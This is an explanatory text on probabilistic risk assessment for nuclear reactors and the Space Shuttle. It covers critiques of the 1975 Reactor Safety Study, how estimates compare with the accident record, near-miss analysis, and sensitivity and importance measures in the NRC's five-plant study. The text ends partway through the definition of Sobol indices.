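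Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, criticize the rule using an example from the study. The study team estimated the probability that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to enter the core of a boiling-water reactor. Each rod fails about once in 10,000 demands, so if the failures are independent, the probability is 1 in a trillion. For the upper limit, the team assumed that when one rod fails, all three fail 1% of the time, which gives 1 in a million. The geometric mean of the two is 1 in a billion.

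Lewis and colleagues write that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They consider the lower limit absurdly low, and see no reason to think that the true value is lognormal or that the two limits lie symmetrically around it. An ordinary average of the limits would have given 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher than the procedure's result. The lognormal has another problem here, which they don't mention. If the limits are its 5th and 95th percentiles, the error factor is 1,000 and the mean is about 7 in a million, seven times the upper limit.

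They also describe a better approach. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had found one case, at a German reactor, in which a test showed that the whole emergency shutdown system was inoperable. One failure in 659 reactor-years is 0.0015 per year. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system would be out of action when needed is about 0.0015 × 2/52, or 6 in 100,000. This was four to five times the study's estimate for the system. A single event is weak evidence, but this calculation is at least based on an observed failure.

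### What Lewis's group concluded

The Commission had set up the review in 1977 after Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study. Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, chaired a group of seven that included past critics and defenders of the study.

The group thought the method was sound and wanted the Commission to use it more. The study had already led engineers to fix a problem with check valves in the affected reactors, which it had identified as the biggest contributor to core melts in pressurised water reactors. The group complained that the Commission had otherwise been slow to act on the results, and that its research and regulation still gave too little priority to small leaks, transients and human error.

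Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions. The study team gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident and often used the cautious values that regulators prefer, both of which made the risk look larger. Weak treatment of common-cause failures and the possible omission of some accident scenarios made it look smaller. For example, the reviewers were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the study claimed.

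The reviewers were certain, however, that the error bounds were too narrow. The team had sometimes derived an entire distribution from a few data points. They had not carried every uncertainty through to the final result, and in the control rod calculation they had used a single number despite a large uncertainty. They had also extended their results from two reactors to 98 others without widening the range. Many of those reactors lacked an automatic pump trip that, at Peach Bottom, cut the calculated chance of a core melt after one type of accident by a factor of ten.

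The choice of experts could also narrow an uncertainty range. Lewis and colleagues found that the specialists who estimated the health effects of radiation had worked honestly but did not represent the full spread of scientific opinion. The reviewers thought credible estimates of cancers caused by low doses ran as high as about five times the study's value.

The reviewers were less worried about the lognormal distribution itself. Some of the data did not look lognormal at all, and some of the fitted curves had every data point on one side. Even so, they judged that the fits they had seen were unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of two or three. They also accepted expert judgement where the experts had relevant experience, and compared it to the betting odds on horses, which closely match race results in the long run. They advised much more caution about failures that nobody had ever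 seen, such as the rupture of a reactor pressure vessel.

Lewis and colleagues most harshly criticized statistical models that ignored how equipment works. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. The last four pressure-relief valves failed after five and a half hours, and the study team wanted to know how likely they had been to fail earlier, when the reactor was hotter and more dangerous. The team assumed that failure times followed an exponential distribution with an average of five and a half hours, and got 63%. But using the observed time as the average always gives 63%, because the chance of failing before the average of an exponential distribution is always 1 − 1/e. The valves had failed because they ran out of compressed air. Lewis and colleagues point out that the same reasoning would give a car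 that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank about a one-in-seven chance of going 500 miles on the next.

They were less concerned about the study's use of medians instead of means, since anyone who knows the distribution can convert one to the other. Given their view of the error bounds, they seem to have been too lenient. If the median stays at 1 in 20,000, the mean is about 1 in 12,000 with an error factor of 5, 1 in 7,500 with a factor of 10, and 1 in 2,400 with a factor of 30. So if the bounds were much too narrow, the expected number of core melts was also too low, unless the median was too high.

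The electricity industry's researchers disagreed with Lewis's group about the numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the study's results were too optimistic by a factor of less than 4 at worst, and were most likely pessimistic. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist in the group, by contrast doubted that anyone could apply the method to a system as complex as a reactor and be highly confident that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could show. A few hundred reactor-years without a core melt could not settle this disagreement. There may have been less disagreement about the width of the error bounds, because Lewis said on *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed they were too narrow.

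### The Commission's response

In 1975 the Commission had praised the study as "soundly based and impressive". It claimed in its press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. In January 1979 its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement withdrawing the Commission's endorsement of the study's executive summary, which Lewis's group had called a poor description of the contents. The Commission also said that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable.

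The same statement supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulation, and the instructions to staff distinguished between relative and absolute probabilities. Staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs, as long as they took the criticisms into account, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. They could estimate the absolute failure probability of a subsystem only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious analysis.

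This rule is sensible for many comparisons. If the estimated failure rate for a type of pump is three times too high, the error affects both of two designs that use the pump, and their ranking may not change. The rule is less reliable when the error concerns dependence. An analysis that understates common causes will overstate the benefit of adding a third identical pump, and may rank it above a different kind of pump that would survive whatever disabled the first two.

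A common defence of studies like this one is that explicit numbers can be corrected, unlike a general assurance that reactors are safe. The dispute over the geometric mean supports this. Lewis and colleagues say the geometric mean attracted the most criticism because it was so well defined mathematically, not because it mattered most to the results. On vaguer questions, each side could only insist that the other was wrong.

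Readers can correct a study's numbers only if they can see where the numbers came from. Lewis and colleagues found the study "inscrutable" and its calculations very hard to follow, and Erdmann and colleagues note that the draft left out some of the trees. The Commission accepted that the peer review had also been inadequate. The defence that the study's numbers are open to correction therefore applies much better to some parts of it than to others.

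### From chosen ranges to plant records

Two official inquiries recommended the 1975 study's method after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, and companies soon used it to assess the Indian Point, Limerick and Zion plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later updated and extended the study with an assessment of five plants.

The inputs changed as well. Erdmann and colleagues report that by 1977 the industry had begun to build a computer file of failures at working plants. The *PRA Procedures Guide*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued in 1983, covers how to collect data from a plant's own test and maintenance reports. It also covers the beta-factor method for common-cause failures, which works like the earlier example in which one in ten of pump A's failures also disabled pump B. If two components each fail once in 1,000 demands, that share gives a probability of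 both failing that is about three times the geometric mean. The more important difference is that analysts can revise the share as they collect new records.

One plant's records are usually too short to use alone, so analysts combine them with wider experience through Bayesian updating. They start with a prior, a distribution that represents what they knew before, and reweight each possible value by how well it predicts the new data. The appendix on failure data had already noted that its lognormals could serve as priors.

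Updating a lognormal takes numerical calculation, however, which is one reason analysts now often use two other distributions for component data. For failures per demand they use the beta distribution, which has parameters a and b and a mean of a/(a + b). If a component then fails k times in n demands, the analyst adds k to a and the n − k successes to b.

The study's range for the probability that a diesel generator fails to start, 0.01 to 0.1, is close to a beta distribution with a = 2 and b = 48. This distribution has a mean of 0.04 and, as a prior, carries about as much weight as 2 failures in 50 starts. If a plant then records 1 failure in 100 starts, the parameters become 3 and 147, the mean falls to 0.02, and the 90% range narrows from 0.007–0.093 to 0.006–0.042.

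The gamma distribution is used the same way for failures per hour or per year. The analyst adds the new failures to one parameter and the new operating time to the other. An advantage of both distributions is that their parameters show roughly how much evidence the prior represents, which an error factor does not. Lognormals remain common where analysts have only a range based on judgment.

Updating helps most with equipment that fails often enough to leave a record. Pressure vessels rupture so rarely that a few hundred years without a failure would barely change the prior.

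## Reactor and Space Shuttle estimates compared with what happened

If analysts' 90% ranges are well calibrated, about nine in ten of them should contain the true value. This is fairly easy to check for pumps, because a few years of records are enough to estimate roughly how often they fail. It is much harder to check for core melts and lost spacecraft, because only a handful of these accidents have occurred, and a wide range of true frequencies could have produced them.

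*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report by staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes studies in which the failure rates of ordinary components in plants' risk assessments generally agreed with later operating records. This agreement is a weak test of the estimates, because analysts had taken many of the rates from operating experience. The frequencies of initiating events are a better test. Early assessments relied on expert judgement for these frequencies, and the experts set them too high.

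So the basic inputs were roughly right or too cautious. If accidents have been more common than the models implied, those inputs are probably not the reason.

### Counting core melts

*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014), a critique of the industry's figures, counts eight commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted: one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, three at Fukushima, two at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, so the observed rate is about one core melt per 1,900 reactor-years.

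Chance could easily have made the number of accidents higher or lower than eight. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly n accidents is:

P(n) = e^(−μ) × μⁿ / n!

If the expected number of accidents, μ, is 4.0, there is a 5% chance of eight or more. If μ is 14.4, there is a 5% chance of eight or fewer. Dividing both values of μ by 15,247 reactor-years gives a 90% interval from 1 in 3,800 to 1 in 1,100 per reactor-year. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 gave a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000, which lies just below this interval.

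That looks like a miss for the study, but the result depends on which accidents count. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, count only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and treat Fukushima as one accident. Siu and colleagues also give a figure for American reactors alone. Applying the same Poisson calculation to each count gives:

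| Accidents counted | Reactor-years | Observed rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 worldwide (Raju) | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 3,800 to 1 in 1,100 |
| 6 worldwide, with Fukushima as one (Raju) | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 5,800 to 1 in 1,300 |
| 3 worldwide (Benjamin and colleagues) | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 1,900 |
| 1 in the United States (Siu and colleagues) | 3,840 | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 75,000 to 1 in 810 |

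Counting three accidents puts the observed rate inside the 1975 range. The American record alone gives an interval wide enough to cover nearly all of that range.

People who agree on the number of accidents may still disagree about which ones to count. Siu and colleagues list six, including Fermi 1, an American reactor that Raju leaves out as experimental, but not Greifswald or either accident at Saint-Laurent. They also collect estimates that other researchers published after Fukushima, which range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. The highest comes from dividing the three Fukushima meltdowns by the 1,900 reactor-years of boiling-water reactors with similar containments. Choosing the group of reactors after seeing where the accident happened reliably produces a high rate.

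Raju says that counting Fukushima as one accident is incorrect, because all three reactors contribute to the total of reactor-years. Counting three is right for the average rate. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are weaker evidence than three unrelated accidents would be, and the interval in the table's top row is too narrow.

### The critics' reading and the regulator's

Raju mainly disputes the figures for newer reactors. Areva put the core-damage frequency of its EPR at about 1 in 1.4 million per year, Westinghouse put its AP1000 at 1 in 2 million, and officials of India's nuclear operator gave 1 in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. Starting from a uniform prior and counting Fukushima only once, Raju finds a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true frequency is 1 in 10 million or less.

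The arithmetic is correct, but it mostly refutes the claim that the existing fleet was that safe, which nobody had made. None of the eight accidents happened in these designs. Raju answers that the conclusion holds even if safety has improved exponentially over time. This partly addresses the objection, but a new design could differ from the old reactors by more than a smooth trend would imply.

A simpler reason to doubt a figure of 1 in 10 million is that the analysts may have overlooked something. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they missed a cause of core melt that occurs once in 10,000 years on average. That possibility alone adds 1 in 10 million to the mean, which doubles the estimate. To defend the original figure, the analysts would have to be more than 99.9% sure that they had missed no such cause.

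Siu and colleagues object to using accident counts at all. A worldwide rate treats all reactors as "exchangeable", meaning they share one design and always run under the same conditions. Estimates for American plants alone range from 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per year, and owners have made many changes since Three Mile Island. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, people outside the country where an accident happened commonly respond, "we don't build our reactors that way".

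Differences between plants can't explain why a whole fleet has more accidents than predicted, though they make a world average a poor guide to any one plant. The expected number of accidents in a fleet is the sum of the expected numbers at each plant, however much the plants differ, so if every plant's estimate were right, the total would be about right too.

A better defence of the 1975 study is that it modelled two American plants, while seven of Raju's eight accidents happened in other countries. At the study's central estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in 3,840 American reactor-years is 17%. At the upper end of its range, 1 in 4,000, the chance is 62%. Three Mile Island is therefore some evidence for the upper end, but it hardly refutes the study.

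More recent American estimates will be just as hard to check. Siu and colleagues collected figures for 61 reactors and again found an average of about 1 in 20,000. However, the newer assessments include fires and earthquakes, which the 1975 study did not estimate numerically. The average implies a 5% chance of a core-damage accident in the whole American fleet in ten years. Even if the true frequency were several times higher, a decade without such an accident would still be likely.

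Most of these assessments don't state an uncertainty range. Among the 1980s studies that did, the 95th percentile was typically about ten times the 5th, an EF of about 3. Siu and colleagues explain that such ranges usually cover only uncertainty about the model's parameters, such as failure rates, and leave out doubts about the model itself and about scenarios the analysts never included. There is therefore no reason to expect such a range to contain the true frequency 90% of the time.

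### Wrong numbers or missing scenarios

Benjamin and colleagues try to separate these two kinds of error. They attribute Three Mile Island mainly to inadequate diagnostic equipment in the control room, a factor the 1975 study left out when it estimated the chance that emergency cooling would fail. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not then cover. They consider Fukushima the only one of the three accidents that came from a known risk.

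On this reading, known risks have caused one core melt in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000, and the rest of the gap comes from scenarios that analysts had missed or underrated. But a single accident is weak evidence for this, since the 90% interval for the rate runs from 1 in 290,000 to 1 in 3,200.

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the total risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the study's estimate. The lower figure is based on three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, and the higher on two in the first 4,000, a period that ends around the time of Chernobyl. Stopping the count soon after an accident makes the rate look higher, so the lower figure is more believable.

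Fukushima is also hard to classify, because analysts could have got either the scenarios or the inputs wrong. The plant had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. Raju points out that if each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing together would be about 1 in 85 billion. More accurate failure rates for the generators wouldn't have changed that estimate much. Analysts needed a tree that included the scenario of one wave flooding nearly all the generators and, as an input, a good estimate of how often such a wave would come.

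Analysts sometimes find a missing scenario before an accident exposes it. Early assessments concentrated on reactors running at full power. In about 1990, a French study found that the risk of core damage during shutdown and low-power operation could be comparable under some conditions. Siu and colleagues report that the NRC then commissioned similar analyses of two American plants.

### The Space Shuttle

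Estimates for the Space Shuttle are easier to test because it flew 135 times and had two fatal accidents. Challenger broke up during launch on the 25th flight, in 1986, and Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003.

According to Big Think, the physicist Richard Feynman criticized NASA's safety calculations after the Challenger accident, noting that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. At that rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years before expecting to lose one. The space news site collectSPACE reports that NASA's engineers thought the chance was closer to 1 in 100.

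The later figures in this table come from formal risk assessments:

| Estimate | Chance of losing a shuttle, per flight |
|---|---|
| Managers before the Challenger accident | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers before the Challenger accident | about 1 in 100 |
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 |
| Two limited assessments in the 1990s | 1 in 131 and 1 in 234 |
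| NASA assessment presented in 2006 | 1 in 67 (90% range 1 in 100 to 1 in 45) |
| NASA assessment of 2009 | 1 in 85 (90% range 1 in 123 to 1 in 59) |

Benjamin and colleagues report the Wiggins, Weatherwax and 1990s figures. The last two rows come from *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues.

The Shuttle had two losses in 135 flights, a rate of 1 in 68, with a 90% Poisson interval from 1 in 380 to 1 in 21. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and 39% if the engineers' had been.

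Hamlin and colleagues say that their 1 in 85 agrees closely with the flight history, which at the time was two losses in 129 flights. But this isn't an independent test, because they knew about both accidents when they built the model. The 22 flights after Columbia provide a little new evidence. All of them returned safely, which had a 77% chance if the risk was 1 in 85 and a 32% chance if it was 1 in 20.

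*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's model and 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. According to collectSPACE, the estimated risk was 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. Benjamin and colleagues, drawing on the same work, give 1 in 12 for the first flight. Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not yet addressed its main causes. It fell substantially only after the accidents had made those causes obvious.

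The retrospective figures are also model outputs, and they may be somewhat high. If the risk was 1 in 9 and then 1 in 10, NASA had only a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss. The figures are still believable for a new launch vehicle. Benjamin and colleagues count 390 failures in 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999, or about 1 in 11. Most of those rockets carried no crew, but a manager who looked up their failure rate would have made a much better estimate than 1 in 100,000.

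Benjamin and colleagues also estimate how much risk a good analysis before the Challenger accident would have missed. They replace the retrospective model's early probabilities for booster failure and debris strikes with modern values, as if neither the Challenger nor the Columbia accident had revealed anything. Just before the Challenger accident, the full risk was about five times the risk calculated with these substitutions. A detailed assessment would have given about 1 in 50 when the full risk was 1 in 10.

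This calculation is hypothetical, and an analyst at the time might have done better or worse. But it suggests that underrated scenarios account for a factor of about 5 in the managers' 10,000-fold error. Most of the remaining factor of 2,000 probably reflects the lack of any serious calculation. A National Academies review after the accident quotes NASA's definition of risk as "the chance (qualitative)" of losing people or equipment. Hamlin and colleagues say that NASA's qualitative methods had made it impossible to add up the risks.

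The gap from missed scenarios seems to depend on how new the technology is. Benjamin and colleagues estimate from the failure histories of uncrewed rockets that the initial risk was about 10 times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, 3 times for the American Atlas, and about equal to it for Delta. Delta's designers had started from an existing rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

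### How much to widen a range

None of these comparisons yields a hit rate, the share of ranges that contain the true value, because that requires many ranges with known answers. Twenty would be enough to distinguish 90% ranges that contain the true value 90% of the time from ones that contain it only half the time. Fewer than 15 of the 20 would contain it with a probability of about 1% in the first case, and 15 or more would with a probability of about 2% in the second. Analysts could run this test on estimates for valves and relays, but not on estimates for catastrophes, because there aren't twenty kinds of catastrophe with known frequencies.

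If Britton and colleagues are right about experts, a claimed 90% range for a rare event may contain the true value only about 50% of the time. The central 50% of a normal distribution extends 0.674 standard deviations on either side of the middle, compared with 1.645 for the central 90%, so s must be larger than claimed by a factor of 1.645/0.674, or about 2.4. A claimed EF of 3 then becomes about 15, as in the earlier example, and an EF of 5 becomes about 51.

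The correction widens the range for the 1975 reactor estimate, which had an error factor of 5, to between about 1 in a million and 1 in 400. The range now includes every observed rate in the reactor table, but the mean rises from 1 in 12,000 to about 1 in 1,200, which is higher than any of those rates.

Widening the range while keeping the median assumes that the estimate was as likely to be too high as too low. Missing scenarios can only make it too low, so an analyst worried about them should also raise the median. If the 1975 median is multiplied by 4, as the three-accident comparison suggests, and the error factor stays at 5, the range becomes 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 1,000, with a mean of about 1 in 3,100. This fits the record much better, as expected, since the multiplier came from that record. For a technology with no accidents to count, analysts would have to guess the multiplier.

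### Near misses

Near misses are far more common than accidents, so they offer another way to check a model. The NRC has systematically analysed near misses, which it calls precursors, since 1979, when it set up a programme in response to the review by Lewis's group.

For each event, analysts put what went wrong into the plant's model and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. In the invented plant with two pumps and a shared valve, suppose outside power fails while pump A is broken. Core damage then occurs if pump B fails or the valve sticks, so the conditional probability of core damage is about 1 in 100. If pump A had been out of service without a power failure, the analysts would instead calculate how much the pump's absence raised the probability of core damage over that period.

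Events that score at least 1 in a million generally count as precursors. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten for 2024. In one, which scored 4 in a million, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost outside power and shut down automatically, and its diesel generators and backup feedwater pumps started. An event that the NRC identified at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002 scored at least 1 in 1,000.

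American plants had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years of the programme. Two of them, both losses of outside power, contributed about 65% of the total risk. The number of precursors can therefore fall while the risk rises, and another serious event would change the total risk substantially. Hunter finds no significant trend in the overall rate of precursors or their total risk, but notes that diesel generators accounted for 16 precursors in the latest three years, which ties the programme's record.

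Precursors test only part of a model. They show whether power failures and broken generators are as common as the model assumes, and they sometimes reveal a combination of failures that nobody had considered. But the remaining steps to core damage didn't happen, so their probabilities still come from the model. If the model understates the chance that one cause will disable both pumps, it will also understate how close a near miss came to core damage.

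Without such a model, people can easily take a near miss as reassurance. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* notes that the rubber O-rings sealing the shuttle's booster joints had a long history of erosion, which the original design had not anticipated. Hot gas burned through two of them on Challenger's last flight. Suppose seals had eroded on ten flights and held each time. Even if each of those flights had a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, the chance of surviving all ten would be 35%.

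Paté-Cornell writes that the crew of BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico made the same mistake before the 2010 blowout. They had seen several near misses, and hoped that because the well had not yet failed catastrophically, it would not do so while they were responsible for it.

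## Sensitivity analysis in the five-plant reactor study of 1990

Analysts can test a model by comparing it with accidents and near misses, or by sensitivity analysis, which means changing the model's inputs and assumptions and measuring how much the result changes. They use sensitivity analysis to find out which failure contributes most to the risk, which input contributes most to the uncertainty, or which modelling assumption would change the answer if it were wrong. These questions are easy to confuse, but they can have different answers for the same reactor.

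The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually known by its document number, NUREG-1150, updated the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. It covered five plants: Surry and Peach Bottom, which were also in the 1975 study, and Sequoyah, Grand Gulf and Zion. The analysts modelled the plants as they stood in about March 1988.

### What the analysts sampled

The analysts estimated how often accidents would damage the core, whether the containment building around the reactor would then hold, how much radioactive material would escape, and how many people it would harm. Many earlier studies had used single best values even for very uncertain inputs. The analysts instead gave distributions to the inputs that seemed uncertain and important, and propagated them with Latin hypercube sampling, a version of Monte Carlo that spreads its draws evenly over each distribution.

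The analysts could not sample every input because the computers of the time limited the number they could include. The NRC explains that they chose inputs partly on the basis of earlier risk assessments, discussions with specialists and limited sensitivity analyses. This is slightly circular, because an input that analysts hold fixed contributes nothing to the calculated uncertainty, however important it really is.

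The schedule left no time to sample the inputs to the last stage, which estimated harm to the public, so the analysts used single values for everything except the weather. The 1990 ranges for cancer deaths therefore leave out the uncertainty about the effects of low doses of radiation that Lewis's group had pointed out in the 1975 study.

### Distributions from experts

According to *Analysis of core damage frequency from internal events*, a companion report, the analysts consulted experts on important questions that fault trees, failure records and computer simulations could not settle. One was the pressure at which Surry's containment building would fail. Its design pressure was 45 pounds per square inch, and the study's mean estimate of its failure pressure, which relied heavily on expert judgement, was 126.

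Seven panels of 3 to 10 experts considered 28 such issues. The NRC describes the procedure:

1. Specialists in decision analysis trained the experts to express their beliefs as probabilities, warned them about overconfidence, and had them practise on almanac questions with known answers.
2. The analysts presented each issue and the relevant data, and suggested ways to break it into parts.
3. The experts spent one to four months on their own analyses.
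4. They met to discuss their methods, but not their numerical answers, because people tend to drift towards the opinion of a group.
5. Interviewers then obtained each expert's distribution, nearly always in private.
6. The analysts combined the distributions with equal weights, and each expert checked the record of his or her own judgement.

This was a large improvement on the procedures that Lewis's group had criticized, and readers could see where the numbers came from. But practice on almanac questions doesn't show that experts' judgements about molten reactor cores are well calibrated. The NRC acknowledges that the resulting distributions for core damage and risk are subjective. It still uses expert judgement where data are sparse. *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024) sets out its current approach.

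Equal weights also don't give the experts equal influence on the mean. Suppose three experts put the median of a probability at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, all with the same error factor. If the analyst averages their distributions, the third expert's distribution accounts for 90% of the mean. Removing the first expert would raise the mean by about half, and removing the third would cut it by about 85%.

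### The results for Surry

For each plant, the analysts drew a histogram of the sampled results and marked the 5th percentile, median, mean and 95th percentile. The table gives some of the NRC's figures for Surry, converted to core-damage accidents per million years of operation. "Internal causes" are mostly equipment failures and operator errors, but by convention they also include the loss of outside power. A station blackout is the loss of both outside power and the plant's own backup generators.

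| Cause | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All internal causes | 6.8 | 23 | 40 | 130 |
| Station blackout, long-term | 0.61 | 8.2 | 22 | 95 |
| Station blackout, short-term | 0.11 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 23 |
| Leak into low-pressure pipes | 0.00004 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Fire | 0.54 | 8.3 | 11 | 38 |
| Earthquakes, Livermore model | 0.39 | 15 | 120 | 440 |
| Earthquakes, EPRI model | 0.30 | 6.1 | 25 | 100 |

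For internal causes at Surry, the 95th percentile is 19 times the 5th. The 1975 study's range was slightly wider, a factor of 25, but it had to cover 100 reactors rather than one.

The NRC warns that an estimated mean could vary by about a factor of two because of sampling alone. The means are especially unstable for some radioactive releases. For late containment failure at Surry, the mean release of many groups of radioactive elements is above the 95th percentile, as the mean is for a lognormal whose error factor exceeds 224.

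### Which events contribute most to the risk

Fussell–Vesely importance is the share of the risk that comes from cut sets containing a given event. Where the rare-event approximation holds, it equals the fraction by which the risk would fall if the event never happened:

Fussell–Vesely importance = (R − R₀) / R

R is the estimated risk, and R₀ is the risk recalculated with the event's probability set to zero. The NRC made this calculation for Surry's internal causes under the name "risk reduction":

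| Event | Reduction in core-damage frequency if it never happened |
|---|---|
| Loss of outside power | 61% |
| Diesel generator 1 fails to start | 25% |
| Failure to restore power between 3 and 7 hours after losing it | 24% |
| Failure to repair the diesel generators | 18% to 21% |

These percentages add up to more than 100% because the events occur in the same cut sets. Most blackout sequences need both a loss of outside power and a generator failure, so preventing either one would stop them.

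Risk achievement worth measures the opposite change. It is the risk with the event certain to happen, R₁, divided by the present risk:

Risk achievement worth = R₁ / R

In the two-pump cooling system, the valve has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and each pump 1 in 100. The valve and the pair of pumps each account for half the risk, so the valve and each pump have a Fussell–Vesely importance of 50%. But if the valve were certain to fail, the system would always fail, and the risk would be 5,000 times higher. If one pump were certain to fail, the other would still work 99% of the time, and the risk would be only about 50 times higher. A manager would therefore rank the valve and pumps equally when choosing what to improve, but would worry far more about the valve when deciding what the plant can run without during repairs. The regulator's software, which Smith and colleagues document,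 calculates several importance measures for each basic event.

The rankings also depend on which harm is measured. The "leak into low-pressure pipes" in the table would start with the failure of two valves that separate the reactor's high-pressure water from weaker pipes outside the containment building. The weaker pipes would probably burst, letting radioactive material bypass the containment. This accident accounts for only 4% of Surry's mean core-damage frequency from internal causes, compared with 68% for station blackouts. Yet it is the main source of the risk of early deaths, because the release would come before people had finished evacuating.

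### Which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty

An event can contribute a lot to the risk and little to the uncertainty if its probability is well known. For the uncertainty in core-damage frequency from internal causes, the NRC found that the most important inputs at Surry were:

- the probability that the diesel generators fail to start
- the probability that they fail within six hours of running
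- the frequency of losing outside power
- the frequency of the leak into low-pressure pipes

No single event dominated. Power loss and generator failures rank high on both the risk list and the uncertainty list. Failure to restore power appears only on the risk list, and the leak appears only on the uncertainty list.

The leak is on the uncertainty list because its frequency is poorly known. The 5th percentile is about once in 26 billion years, the 95th is about once in 190,000 years, and the mean is 33 times the median. A lognormal with that mean and median would have a standard deviation of about 52 accidents per million years, which is more than the mean for all internal causes together. The real distribution isn't lognormal, since its lower tail is much longer than its upper one, but the calculation shows how something that supplies 4% of the mean can contribute substantially to the uncertainty.

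For a product of independent lognormals, the squared logs of the inputs' error factors add, so each input's share of the log variance is its own squared log divided by the total. With error factors of 3, 10 and 30, the squared logs are 1.2, 5.3 and 11.6. They total 18.1, so the product has an error factor of exp(√18.1), or about 70.

| Error factor of the input | Share of log variance | Total EF if this input's ln EF is halved |
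|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 63 |
| 10 | 29% | 43 |
| 30 | 64% | 22 |

Halving ln EF means taking the square root of the error factor, so 30 becomes 5.5. This change alone would cut the total EF from 70 to about 22. Learning the first input exactly would reduce it only to 61, so research on that input would barely help until someone had reduced the uncertainty in the others.

Fussell–Vesely importance is the same for all three inputs. If they are the probabilities of the only events in the only cut set, setting any of them to zero removes all the risk, so each has an importance of 100%. The risk achievement worth of each event is 1 divided by its probability, so it depends on how rare the event is but not on how uncertain that probability is.

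If the widest input were narrowed and its median stayed the same, the mean of the product would also fall, from 28 times the product's median to about 6 times. An analyst shouldn't count on this fall before doing the research, because the new evidence might raise the input's median instead. Averaged over all the results the research might produce, the new mean equals the present mean.

When a model is too complicated for a formula, analysts can estimate the inputs' contributions from the Monte Carlo draws. One common measure is rank correlation, which is calculated by ranking an input's draws and the corresponding results, then finding the correlation between the ranks. For the three inputs above it would be about 0.25, 0.52 and 0.79. Using ranks prevents a few enormous draws from determining the answer, but the measure works only if the risk consistently rises or consistently falls with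 the input. If an operator can do equal harm by acting too early or too late, the correlation between timing and risk could be close to zero even though timing strongly affects the risk.

### One input at a time

The simplest sensitivity test is to move one input to a high value, leave the others at their medians, and repeat for each input. It is easy to carry out and explain, but it misses interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

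In the two-pump system, with an EF of 10 for each pump, raising one pump's failure probability to its 95th percentile increases the system's from 0.0002 to 0.0011. Raising only the other pump's gives the same increase of 0.0009, which suggests that raising both would add 0.0018. But raising both adds 0.0099, bringing the system's failure probability to 0.0101, so testing the pumps separately misses more than four-fifths of the combined effect.

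Surry has a similar interaction. Operators can cool the core by pumping in water and letting it out through relief valves, which the NRC estimates cuts the core-damage frequency by a factor of about 1.4. They can also borrow water and equipment from the neighbouring reactor through connecting pipes, which cuts it by a factor of about 3. The NRC notes that the first option would reduce the frequency by much more without the connecting pipes. An analyst who tested that option only with the pipes in place would underestimate its benefit at a plant that lacked them.

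Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together over their whole ranges. Variance-based indices, also called Sobol indices, then divide up the variance of the result Y. The first-order index of an input X is:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

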